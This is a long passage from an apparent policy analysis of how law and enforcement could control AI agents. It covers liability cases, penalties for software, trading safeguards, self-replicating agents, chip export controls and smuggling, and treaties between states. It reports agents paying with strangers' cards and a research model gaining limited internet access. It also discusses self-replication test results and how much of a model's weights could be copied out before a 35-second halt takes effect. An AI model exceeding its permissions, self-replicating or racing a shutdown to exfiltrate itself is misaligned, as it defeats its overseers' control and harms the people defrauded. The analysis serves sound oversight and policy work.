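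The Ninth Circuit judges kept their ruling narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them as saying they were not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, such as a claim for damages. They also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users into criminals. In comments on the same article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where users stand if Perplexity is not responsible, since Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against them. He expects courts to examine how much each AI company does for its users and to hold it responsible once it crosses a line that is still undefined.

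Amazon has since turned to contract law and blocking. On 20 September it began to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, though Meta had said Muse could not see passwords. The next day Amazon filed a new complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

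Websites usually turn away automated visitors with a file called robots.txt, which lists the names of unwanted programs, though a program can ignore the file. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, points out that Muse gave no name that Amazon could list.

Developers have a reason to keep their agents anonymous, because a shop can refuse an agent that identifies itself. Amazon complains that agents bypass its personalised recommendations, and Perplexity says Amazon wants to protect its advertising from a competitor. A law requiring agents to identify themselves would help investigators trace fraud, but it would also help big websites shut out rivals. Legislators could limit the grounds for refusal, or let an agent prove it has a registered owner, whose name would be revealed only if a court asks.

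### Developer, deployer or agent?

Courts have so far tended to hold the deployer responsible. Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about bereavement fares, and the airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$800. A Californian law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

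An employer generally has to pay for the harm its employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Applying this rule to agents would make the travel company pay for the 40 tickets without anyone having to prove what it knew. That seems fair, since the company could easily have told its agents not to use other people's cards. But the rule does little to deter a company that owns almost nothing, as Shavell's model of accidents predicts.

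Some faults are much cheaper for the developer to fix than for the companies that deploy the model. Suppose 10,000 companies use a model that sometimes tries stray card numbers. This costs the public $1,000 a year per company, or $10 million in total, and retraining the model would cost $2 million. No deployer would spend that to avoid a $1,000 bill, but a developer liable for the whole $10 million would. But if the developer pays for everything, deployers can give reckless instructions without paying for the harm. It therefore makes sense for both to be liable, with the larger share falling on whoever could have prevented the harm more cheaply.

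A new European directive holds makers liable for defective software sold after 9 December 2026, without proof of negligence. It compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so the airline could not use it to recover the price of its tickets. It also exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Ansari cites a separate criticism that the AI Act gives developers duties but leaves largely unresolved who answers for harm after deployment.

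Making the agent itself liable has attracted less support. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering whether to give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons". More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because manufacturers might use that status to escape responsibility, and the European Union did not pursue the idea. O'Keefe and colleagues would give agents legal duties, but they still want developers and users to keep their own legal duties.

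Maritime law allows liability to attach to a thing. A creditor can sue a ship and have it arrested in port and sold, even if the owner is abroad and refuses to appear. This works because the ship is valuable and the owner can't copy it. An instance of an AI agent costs almost nothing to replace. If a law required a $10,000 deposit for every agent, but a thousand copies shared one deposit, it would provide only $10 per copy. A creditor would do better to seize the server the agent runs on, which is expensive and can't be copied.

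### Penalties for software

Erasing the instance that bought the tickets would achieve very little, since it was going to disappear that evening anyway. Penalties on software work mainly by taking away the means to offend again, so they have to apply to more than one instance.

| Measure | What it stops | How an offender could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel credentials | Business with sites and banks that check them | Use sites that don't check, or register under another company |
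| Cut off compute | All instances at one provider | Move to another provider or buy chips |
| Freeze assets | Payment for chips and services | Keep money in other people's names |
| Order retraining | The same fault in every updated copy | Keep running the old version |
| Delete the model and all saved states | Every copy the court can reach | Keep a hidden copy |

Cancelling credentials is the quickest of these and the easiest to reverse if the regulator has made a mistake. The cancellation should apply to the deployer as well as to the model's fingerprint, because the fingerprint is easy to change.

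In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Everalbum had built those models itself. If a travel company used another company's model for fraud, deleting the model would punish its developer and thousands of other customers for something they had not done. If the model were a conscious mind, deletion would also amount to killing every copy for what one copy did. Ordering the developer to retrain the model is usually more proportionate, though the new version needs new tests. Neither order affects open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

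### Automated trading

Financial markets have the most experience with rules for software that acts on its own. A trading algorithm can place thousands of orders a second, so no human can approve each one. In the 2000s, some American brokers let fast-trading customers send unchecked orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identity. By one estimate, 38% of American share trading in 2009 reached the market this way.

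The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to ban this in January 2010. On 6 May, before the rule was final, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what is now known as the Flash Crash. The SEC adopted its Market Access Rule that November. Under the rule, a broker must automatically check every order before it reaches the market and block any that exceed the customer's credit limit or look like errors. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

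The rule did not prevent the next disaster, at the broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers, and the update accidentally switched on an old function that was still on the eighth. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the company lost over $460 million. Staff had received automated emails about an error before trading opened, but nobody acted on them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

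Later cases followed a similar pattern. Goldman Sachs paid $7 million in 2015 over a flood of mispriced options orders, and Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million in 2016 because its controls had failed to stop orders that caused several sudden price drops. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the rest went to a selling algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

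European rules that took effect in 2018 also require each firm to record which algorithm was behind an order and to have a "kill" function that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. The United States has been more reluctant to examine trading software. In 2015 its derivatives regulator, the CFTC, proposed giving itself access to traders' source code without a subpoena. Firms objected that this would endanger their trade secrets, and the CFTC withdrew the plan in 2020.

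Tracing human offenders has been slow. American regulators needed nearly five months to publish their reconstruction of the 2010 Flash Crash. Prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, only in April 2015. They accused him of contributing to the crash by using software to place large orders he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a single database linking every order to a customer, which took many years.

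A payment company could do the broker's job for AI agents. It could refuse any purchase above an agent's signed limit, and it could stop all of a deployer's agents at once. But trading is easier to control, because every order must go through a broker to one of a limited number of exchanges. An agent on the web can do harm without buying anything, such as by logging in with a stolen password. Knight also had a strong reason to want good controls, because it lost far more from its own error than it paid in fines, whereas the travel company profits when its agent pays with a stranger's card.

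### Agents without a cooperating owner

So far there has always been a company to fine. An agent that copied itself to a new computer and paid its own bills would have no deployer, and its developer might be unable to reach it. People could also release such an agent deliberately, using stolen or open weights.

In April 2025 the British institute AISI published RepliBench, a set of 20 groups of tests covering the abilities an AI would need to spread by itself, such as obtaining money and computers, copying weights, and staying in operation. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best of the five models tested was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries. On the hardest versions of the tests, this was true in only nine groups. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weakly protected weights, but they struggled to pass providers' identity checks and to set up copies that would last.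 AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

Progress since then has been fast. AISI reported in December 2025 that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though it still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed and had not seen models try to replicate spontaneously. In 2026 the research group Palisade reported that agents could copy working models onto deliberately vulnerable test computers without human help. Company networks are usually better defended and monitored, but the newest models can carry out much longer tasks than the ones AISI tested in 2025.

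Developers may have to deal with such an agent before its release. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now runs its most advanced training without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test the barriers, and can use a central system to stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

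Thirty-five seconds can be fast enough to stop a large model from being copied out in full, but not a small one. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, the 1,000-gigabyte file of a trillion-parameter model takes about 13 minutes to copy, so only 4% would get out in that time. A small model of 15 gigabytes would take 12 seconds. The 35 seconds also start only when somebody gives the order, and Knight's staff took most of an hour to stop a program that was losing about $10 million a minute.

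The pause shows that a developer can stop its most valuable work for 11 days when it controls both the model and the machines. If the model had reached computers outside the company's data centres, the developer would have needed help from all of their owners.

### Botnets

Police have some experience removing unwanted software from other people's computers. A botnet is a network of infected machines that criminals control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized hundreds of servers that controlled one of the largest, Emotet. They used those servers to send every infected computer an update that deleted the malware on 25 April. But by November criminals had rebuilt Emotet with the help of another botnet.

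GameOver Zeus was harder to attack because its infected machines passed orders to one another instead of depending on a central server. In 2014 investigators and security companies still disrupted it by feeding the machines false addresses that led to computers the investigators controlled. Both operations used the botnet's own channel for receiving orders. A self-replicating agent might have no such channel, since each copy could decide for itself what to do.

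Investigators could eliminate a population of copies without finding them all on the same day. If each running copy starts b new ones a week and survives for T weeks on average, it leaves behind b × T copies, and the population shrinks when this number is below one. If b is 0.5, the population halves each generation when copies survive one week on average, and grows by half when they survive three. Emotet's return suggests that this calculation can fail if a stored copy is missed. A copy that nobody is running needs no chips or income, and a single forgotten disk could restart the population.

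### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a program on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers maintain. It pools users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily tell who owns which funds. In May 2020 its developers gave up the power to change or stop its central code. In August 2022 the US Treasury put the program on its sanctions list, alleging that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers.

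Six Tornado Cash users sued over the Treasury's sanctions on it, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law allows the government to block the property of foreign persons, but the court held that code which nobody can alter, own or keep others from using is not property. It added that updating the law was a job for Congress. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025.

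Prosecutors had more success against Tornado Cash's developers. In 2024, a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the charges of laundering and breaking sanctions. The code kept running throughout, but the sanctions had some effect while they lasted. Companies that gave people easy access to Tornado Cash withdrew their services, and its use fell sharply at first.

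The ruling would not necessarily protect a self-replicating agent. Its weights may still belong to a developer, and the computers it runs on belong to someone. But a legislature that wants courts to be able to order ownerless software shut down should probably say so in a statute rather than rely on a law about property.

### Cutting off chips, hosting and money

A program like Tornado Cash is small, and its users pay for every computation. A capable agent needs far more hardware. If chips rent for $2.50 an hour each, running 50 instances of a trillion-parameter model on 16 chips costs about $350,000 a year, or $7,000 per instance. An agent that can do a programmer's work could easily earn that if it can open a bank account, find customers and pass the compute provider's identity checks.

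Cutting off those services would therefore stop a large model from operating openly. This would work best if providers acted together, since an agent that loses its account with one company can apply to another within minutes. A shared list of cancelled credentials would help, as would a rule requiring anyone who rents out more than a few chips to know the customer's legal identity.

A human accomplice can defeat most of this. Somebody who signs the rental contract and collects the income looks like an ordinary customer, and may not know that the employer who hired him online is software. This partly helps the regulator, because the accomplice has a name, a bank account and something to lose.

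Cutting off money or computing power works less well against small models. One that fits on a gaming card could run on hijacked home computers, as botnets do. It would need no money for chips or electricity, and no provider could shut it off. Defenders would have to clean the machines faster than it spread, with either the owners' consent or a court order. Home computers can only run small models, which limits what the agent can do, but that limit rises every year as small models improve.

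## How well have controls on computers and chips been enforced?

Cutting off an agent's hardware works only if a government can control who has the chips. The United States has tried to do this since October 2022, when it began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. During the Cold War, it also tried to keep fast computers out of the Soviet Union. Both policies targeted foreign governments, but a regulator of digital minds would also have to decide which machines are powerful enough to control and then track where they go.

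### Supercomputers in the Cold War

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee in Paris called CoCom. Members kept common lists of goods they would not freely sell to communist countries, and any member could veto an exception. The lists set performance thresholds for computers. Selling a machine above the threshold required a licence, which often restricted how the buyer could use it.

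Officials sometimes decided that no conditions would be enough. In 1977 the Carter administration refused to let the American company Control Data sell the Soviet Union a Cyber 76, supposedly for weather research. India was not a communist country, but it had tested a nuclear device, and Washington worried that it might use a weather computer for nuclear weapons research. In 1987 the United States offered India a slower Cray than the one it had asked for, on condition that India used it only for weather research and restricted access to it. These conditions were fairly easy to check because the computer was a single machine in one building and needed the manufacturer's engineers. But India also started its own supercomputer programme, and in 1991 it unveiled a machine built from commercially available processors.

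Smaller computers were easier to smuggle. In late 1983 Swedish and West German customs officers seized parts of an American VAX computer that had travelled through South Africa on its way to the Soviet Union.

The US had to keep raising its thresholds for export licences because ordinary computers kept getting faster. From 1996, an American company needed a licence to sell a civilian customer in Russia or China a computer capable of more than 7 billion theoretical operations a second. By 2002 the limit was 190 billion, 27 times as high. In 1999 Apple ran an advertisement that showed its new desktop computer surrounded by tanks and boasted that the government classed it as a weapon. Buyers could also build a fast cluster by linking many slower machines that didn't need a licence.

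In *Building on the Basics* (1995), Seymour Goodman and colleagues at Stanford argued that governments should set thresholds no lower than they could enforce. Computers are easiest to control when they are few, large and expensive, and depend on the manufacturer for support. The Cray in Delhi fitted this description, unlike the servers that companies were selling by the thousand in the 1990s.

Enforcement continued in the 1990s but became patchy. CoCom closed in 1994, and its successor gave members no veto over one another's sales. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and paid $8.5 million. A 1997 law required American officials to visit every fast computer sold to countries such as Russia and China, but China did not agree to regular visits until 1998, and then only on restrictive terms.

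### The rules on AI chips since 2022

Modern AI chips are closer to the servers of the 1990s than to the Cray, because manufacturers make millions of them and one fits in a suitcase. American rules again depend on performance thresholds, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just below them.

| Date | Change in the rules | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | China needs a licence for chips that are both fast and quick to exchange data with other chips | Nvidia sells China versions with slower connections |
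| October 2023 | The rules cover those versions too, and dozens more countries need licences | Nvidia designs the weaker H20 for China |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence | Smugglers sell over $1 billion of AI chips in about three months, according to the *Financial Times* |
| July 2025 | The government lifts the H20 restriction | China restricts imports of the H20 itself |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | The government allows sales of the stronger H200, case by case | The most advanced Blackwell chips stay banned |

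The Cold War thresholds mostly rose, whereas the chip rules have both tightened and loosened within months. In May 2025 the Trump administration abandoned a Biden-era plan to limit how many chips most countries could buy.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the rules. In 2025 it had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. Much of the checking therefore falls to the companies that sell the chips.

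Those companies can miss smuggling too. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) mentions a broker calling himself William who placed a $120 million order. Nvidia staff carried out an inspection because the order was so large, but Epoch AI counts his 2,400 chips among those smuggled into China.

Ansari points out that export controls depend on someone being able to verify who uses a chip after the sale, detect its resale through another country, and stop restricted customers from renting equivalent computing power. The rules provide no way to do any of this.

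### How many chips have smugglers moved?

A typical smuggling operation begins with a legal sale. The researcher Erich Grunewald told Transformer that a distributor or shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips, relabels them and sends them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. The trade is fairly open in China because reselling the chips is not illegal there.

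Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One of the two methods behind this estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or are missing. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which would imply a total of over 1.1 million if every allegation were true. But many allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. After discounting for this, Epoch AI gets a median of about 530,000 from this method.

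The second method starts from the Chinese market. Reporters had counted roughly 70 to 100 sellers. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave about 700,000 chips.

The assumed detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI based it partly on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and says the true rate could be as low as 10%. The agreement between published estimates also gives only limited support, because they are not independent. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but Epoch AI took part of its market calculation from an earlier version of that work, and a third estimate, by ChinaTalk, started from the same figure.

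Customs records provide more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although countries' trade figures often disagree for other reasons.

C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, together worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, bundled into much larger contracts. An investigator can therefore use public records to prove that smuggling happens, but will see only a small part of it.

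### Prosecutions

The largest criminal case began in March 2026. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* accuses Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun of conspiring to send American-built servers to China. The charges are unproven. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that the case involved at least $2.5 billion. According to Epoch AI, the indictment specifically alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Liaw co-founded the server maker Supermicro, which is not a defendant and says it cooperated with investigators.

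Other cases are much smaller. In one that ended in a plea deal, prosecutors believed 1,776 H100 chips had reached China. According to the attorney general, 17 people were charged over export violations in 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *Blanche Says DOJ Has No Evidence Nvidia or Jensen Huang Broke Laws*).

Civil fines may not be enough to deter smuggling. Smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times their original price, according to Epoch AI. A smuggler who buys $100 million of servers and sells them for $150 million gains $50 million, ignoring expenses. If the chance of being caught is 25%, Becker's condition requires a penalty of more than $200 million. American law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, which is exactly $200 million here.

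In practice the expected fine is much lower, because the government can't always collect from the smugglers it identifies. A shell company that has disappeared cannot pay, as in Shavell's accident model, and suspects abroad may be impossible to arrest. Chang, for example, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges. For people whom American police can arrest, the prospect of up to 20 years in prison is probably a greater deterrent than the fine.

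Large smuggling operations risk being caught with each new shipment, and a single arrest can expose all the earlier ones. But by then the chips from those shipments are in China, and investigators have been better at reconstructing past smuggling than at stopping it.

### Jensen Huang's testimony

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee also quotes his argument that one of Nvidia's systems weighs nearly two tons and would not fit in anybody's pocket. On 3 December 2026 he told the same committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says this was the first time he had acknowledged this.

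Nvidia says it has complied with export law. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, says he believes the company has not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. He told senators that diversion happens further down the supply chain, after Nvidia sells its chips to computer makers. A Justice Department official said on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Attorney General Todd Blanche repeated this on 6 December and said Nvidia had helped with investigations into other companies (ABC News, 2026, *Blanche*). He added that he would charge anyone at Nvidia found to have committed a crime (Ma, 2026, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated' but AG Blanche leaves open*).

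Several senators asked about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Epoch AI quotes a press report that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own survey of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, might be in China, in storage or somewhere else. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia was still investigating.

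If Nvidia obeyed the law, as it says, the case is more worrying for regulators than if it had cheated, because smugglers would be able to move hundreds of thousands of its chips even when the world's largest AI chip maker follows the rules. Counting stock at Megaspeed's sites could show that chips were missing, but not where they had gone.

### Using signal delay to locate a chip

A chip could help show where it is. The usual proposal for doing this relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

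1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its built-in key, as in attestation, and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. The landmark converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If t is the round-trip time in milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most

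300 × t ÷ 2 km

away. A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,500 km. If the landmark is in Singapore, this rules out all of mainland China.

The real distance is usually much shorter than the limit. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre than in empty space, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. An extra 5 milliseconds of delay adds 750 km to the limit, which might be enough to make the result useless. But these errors can only make the chip look further away than it is. A smuggler can delay the reply, but cannot make it arrive sooner than light allows. Sending the signal through a relay in Malaysia does not help the smuggler, because the relay still has to get the answer from the chip in China.

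Landmarks need to be close to the chips they check, especially near a border. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a landmark there could show that a chip had not been moved across the border only if the chip replied within about a millisecond. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers, each costing roughly $25,000 a year. The total would be at most $12.5 million a year, about the price of 400 advanced chips. Its researchers estimate that updating the chips' software would cost less than $1 million, according to Transformer.

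A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could put it in a small device near the landmark, which would respond in the chip's place while the chip worked in China. Doing this for thousands of chips would be expensive. It is much easier to disconnect the chips from the internet or never install the software. The regulator would then know only that a chip was not responding, which could also mean it had broken. To discourage this, the law could require owners to account for missing chips before buying more. Some versions of the idea would also stop an unlicensed chip from starting. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, proposed this in 2025, according to Reuters.

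### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, along with Foster and other House members, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. The first version gave the government 180 days to put this in place. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes a March 2026 version that allows a year and lets the Commerce Department choose the method, which could be signals from the chips or visits by inspectors.

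Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones. The objection is sound because an owner who knows when the inspector will arrive can borrow chips for the day. Owners would find it harder to cheat this way if the regulator used signals from the chips, which it could request at any time.

The industry's main objections concern feasibility, cost and trust. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review and notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. Researchers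 have also demonstrated the method on H100 chips. Feasibility looks like the weakest objection given this evidence and the modest cost estimates, although nobody has yet run such a system on millions of chips whose owners want to defeat it.

Objections about security and trust are harder to dismiss. Chinese officials have questioned whether Nvidia's chips contain hidden controls, and Nvidia has replied that they have no "kill switches" or back doors and that both would be dangerous. Measuring a delay requires neither a kill switch nor a back door, but a foreign customer has to believe this, and might prefer a supplier whose chips do not report to a server approved by Washington. For now, such customers have few alternatives, since Huawei can't even meet demand in China. A mechanism that could also disable chips would be riskier, because a hacker who gained control of it could shut down data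 centres around the world.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a voluntary system that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and can indicate which country a chip is in. At the time, the company would not say whether the system could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A year later Huang presented it to the Senate as a tool to help detect and prevent smuggling, but admitted that some customers and countries might not accept it. Smugglers would presumably refuse to use it, but a voluntary system can still help honest owners notice thefts and give regulators experience with the technology.

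By December 2026 the bill had good prospects but was not yet law. In July, members of Congress moved to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected to the move (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The defence bill text published on 8 December includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, expected the House to vote on the defence bill as early as that week. A former White House official told them that it would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

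The sponsors have modest expectations of tracking. Senator Cotton's office conceded in a letter that "no tool is foolproof". Tracking would mainly give a regulator of digital minds a reasonably current map of where the registered chips are, though not of what they are running.

### Have the controls limited China's computing power?

Epoch AI's median estimate implies that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents of AI compute at the end of 2025, or 9% of the world total, and that about a third of this came from smuggled chips. Without them, China's share would have been about 6%. Smuggling therefore added a lot to China's compute, but China remained far behind the United States.

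The controls on chipmaking equipment have probably done more to keep China behind than the controls on finished chips. ASML's most advanced machines meet all of Goodman's conditions. They are enormous and rare, and they need constant support from the manufacturer. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the total computing power of Huawei's output to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on very generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei can make without these machines. The defence bill would also press American allies to restrict more of this equipment.

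It is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to American enforcement, because China has also limited imports of some chips that the United States was willing to sell. Chinese companies might have bought more if both governments had allowed it.

A ceiling on digital minds would need much tighter enforcement than this. If 16 chips run 50 instances of a large model, as assumed earlier, 660,000 H100-equivalents could run about two million. Export controls can hold back a rival's largest projects while still letting through enough chips to run that many. They do not hinder someone who wants to hold 50 digital minds captive, because that takes only 16 chips, and vendors in China told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 at a time.

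Tighter rules also make smuggling more profitable. Epoch AI thinks stricter controls partly caused the increase in smuggling in 2025. Hanson expected a minimum wage for emulations to have the same effect.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can use chips in other countries instead of smuggling them into China. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the trip, and Fortune (2025) noted that Malaysia's government was looking into it. A trillion-parameter model fits on one ordinary hard drive, so the engineers could carry home a model trained on thousands of chips.

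American rules generally allow such rentals unless the customer is on a sanctions list or uses the chips for a prohibited purpose. At Huang's hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, mentioned reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Location verification would not detect this remote use, because the chips stay where they are supposed to be.

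The rental market for AI chips is far larger than the smuggling trade. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that customers could rent about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and the end of 2025. That is nearly 14 times Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, but it counts all the chips available to rent, not just those Chinese companies use.

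The defence bill would tell the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access. Enforcement would depend on compute providers knowing who their customers are. Huang told the senators that Nvidia struggles to know who rents its chips, because those people are "not my customers". A Chinese developer could rent chips through a company in a third country, much as distillers reached Claude through resellers.

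Rented chips do have advantages for a regulator, because the provider keeps billing records and can cut a customer off within minutes. American officials can't switch off smuggled chips in China. A strict ban on renting might therefore be partly self-defeating, since some of the developers it shut out would turn to smugglers and move their work out of data centres whose operators American officials can question.

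## Can states hold one another to such rules?

A country that limits copying and protects its digital minds has to compete with countries that do neither. Shulman doubted that its rules could survive if laxer countries grew much faster. The strict country might drop its rules to keep up. If it kept them, a rival might become powerful enough to spread its own values, by force if necessary. Shulman thought only some kind of global governance could prevent this.

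### How quickly a laxer country pulls ahead

Suppose two countries start with equal economies. The lax one doubles every L months and the strict one every S months. After t months, the lax economy is larger by a factor of

2^(t/L − t/S).

| Lax economy doubles every | Strict economy doubles every | Lead of the lax economy after a year | Time until it is ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3% annual growth) | 35 years (2% annual growth) | 1% | about 240 years |
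| 1 month | 1.05 months | 49% | 5.8 years |
| 1 month | 2 months | 64 times as large | 6.6 months |

At ordinary growth rates, a strict government would have generations to respond. Shulman was thinking of an economy of emulations that doubles every few weeks, because owners could copy workers as fast as anyone could build computers to run them. That scenario is speculative, and no large economy has sustained a doubling time much shorter than seven years.

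The cost of the rules also matters. If a rule reduces output by 10% once but doesn't slow growth, the strict country's economy stays 10% smaller than it would have been, and the percentage gap doesn't widen. If the economy doubles monthly, the rule sets the country back about five days. Bostrom and Shulman's proposal to store the final states of advanced AIs would cost perhaps 0.1% of the running budget. Even if it slowed growth by 0.1%, the strict country's economy would be less than 1% smaller after a year. A tight limit on copying would reduce output far more, because copying is what makes such an economy grow.

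Military deterrence might not protect the strict country either. Shulman imagined a first strike that wipes out one country, followed by retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. If that population were human, each person would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace its dead from saved states as it rebuilt its hardware, and if it doubled every month, it would be back to full size in just over three months.

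But the lax country also needs chips. Suppose a country with China's 9% share of the world's AI compute abolished all its rules, while strict countries held the other 91% and their rules halved the useful work each chip could do. The strict countries would still do five times as much work as the lax one. They could keep that lead as long as they controlled the machines that make advanced chips.

Otherwise, the strict country needs an agreement that binds its rivals too. No court can reliably fine a great power, so the main penalty for cheating is that the other side stops complying as well. This penalty deters cheating only if the other side finds out in time. Suppose two states start with equal numbers of AI agents, and the one that cheats doubles its number every month while the other doubles every two months. The cheating state will have 1.4 times as many agents as its rival after one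 month and eight times as many after six.

AI companies already worry about this kind of competition. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

### Counting plutonium

Most proposals for AI treaties borrow from nuclear safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Each plant keeps accounts, and inspectors weigh, count and sample the material to check them. For each period they calculate

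material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

Between visits, cameras watch the stores and seals show whether anyone has opened a container, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again.

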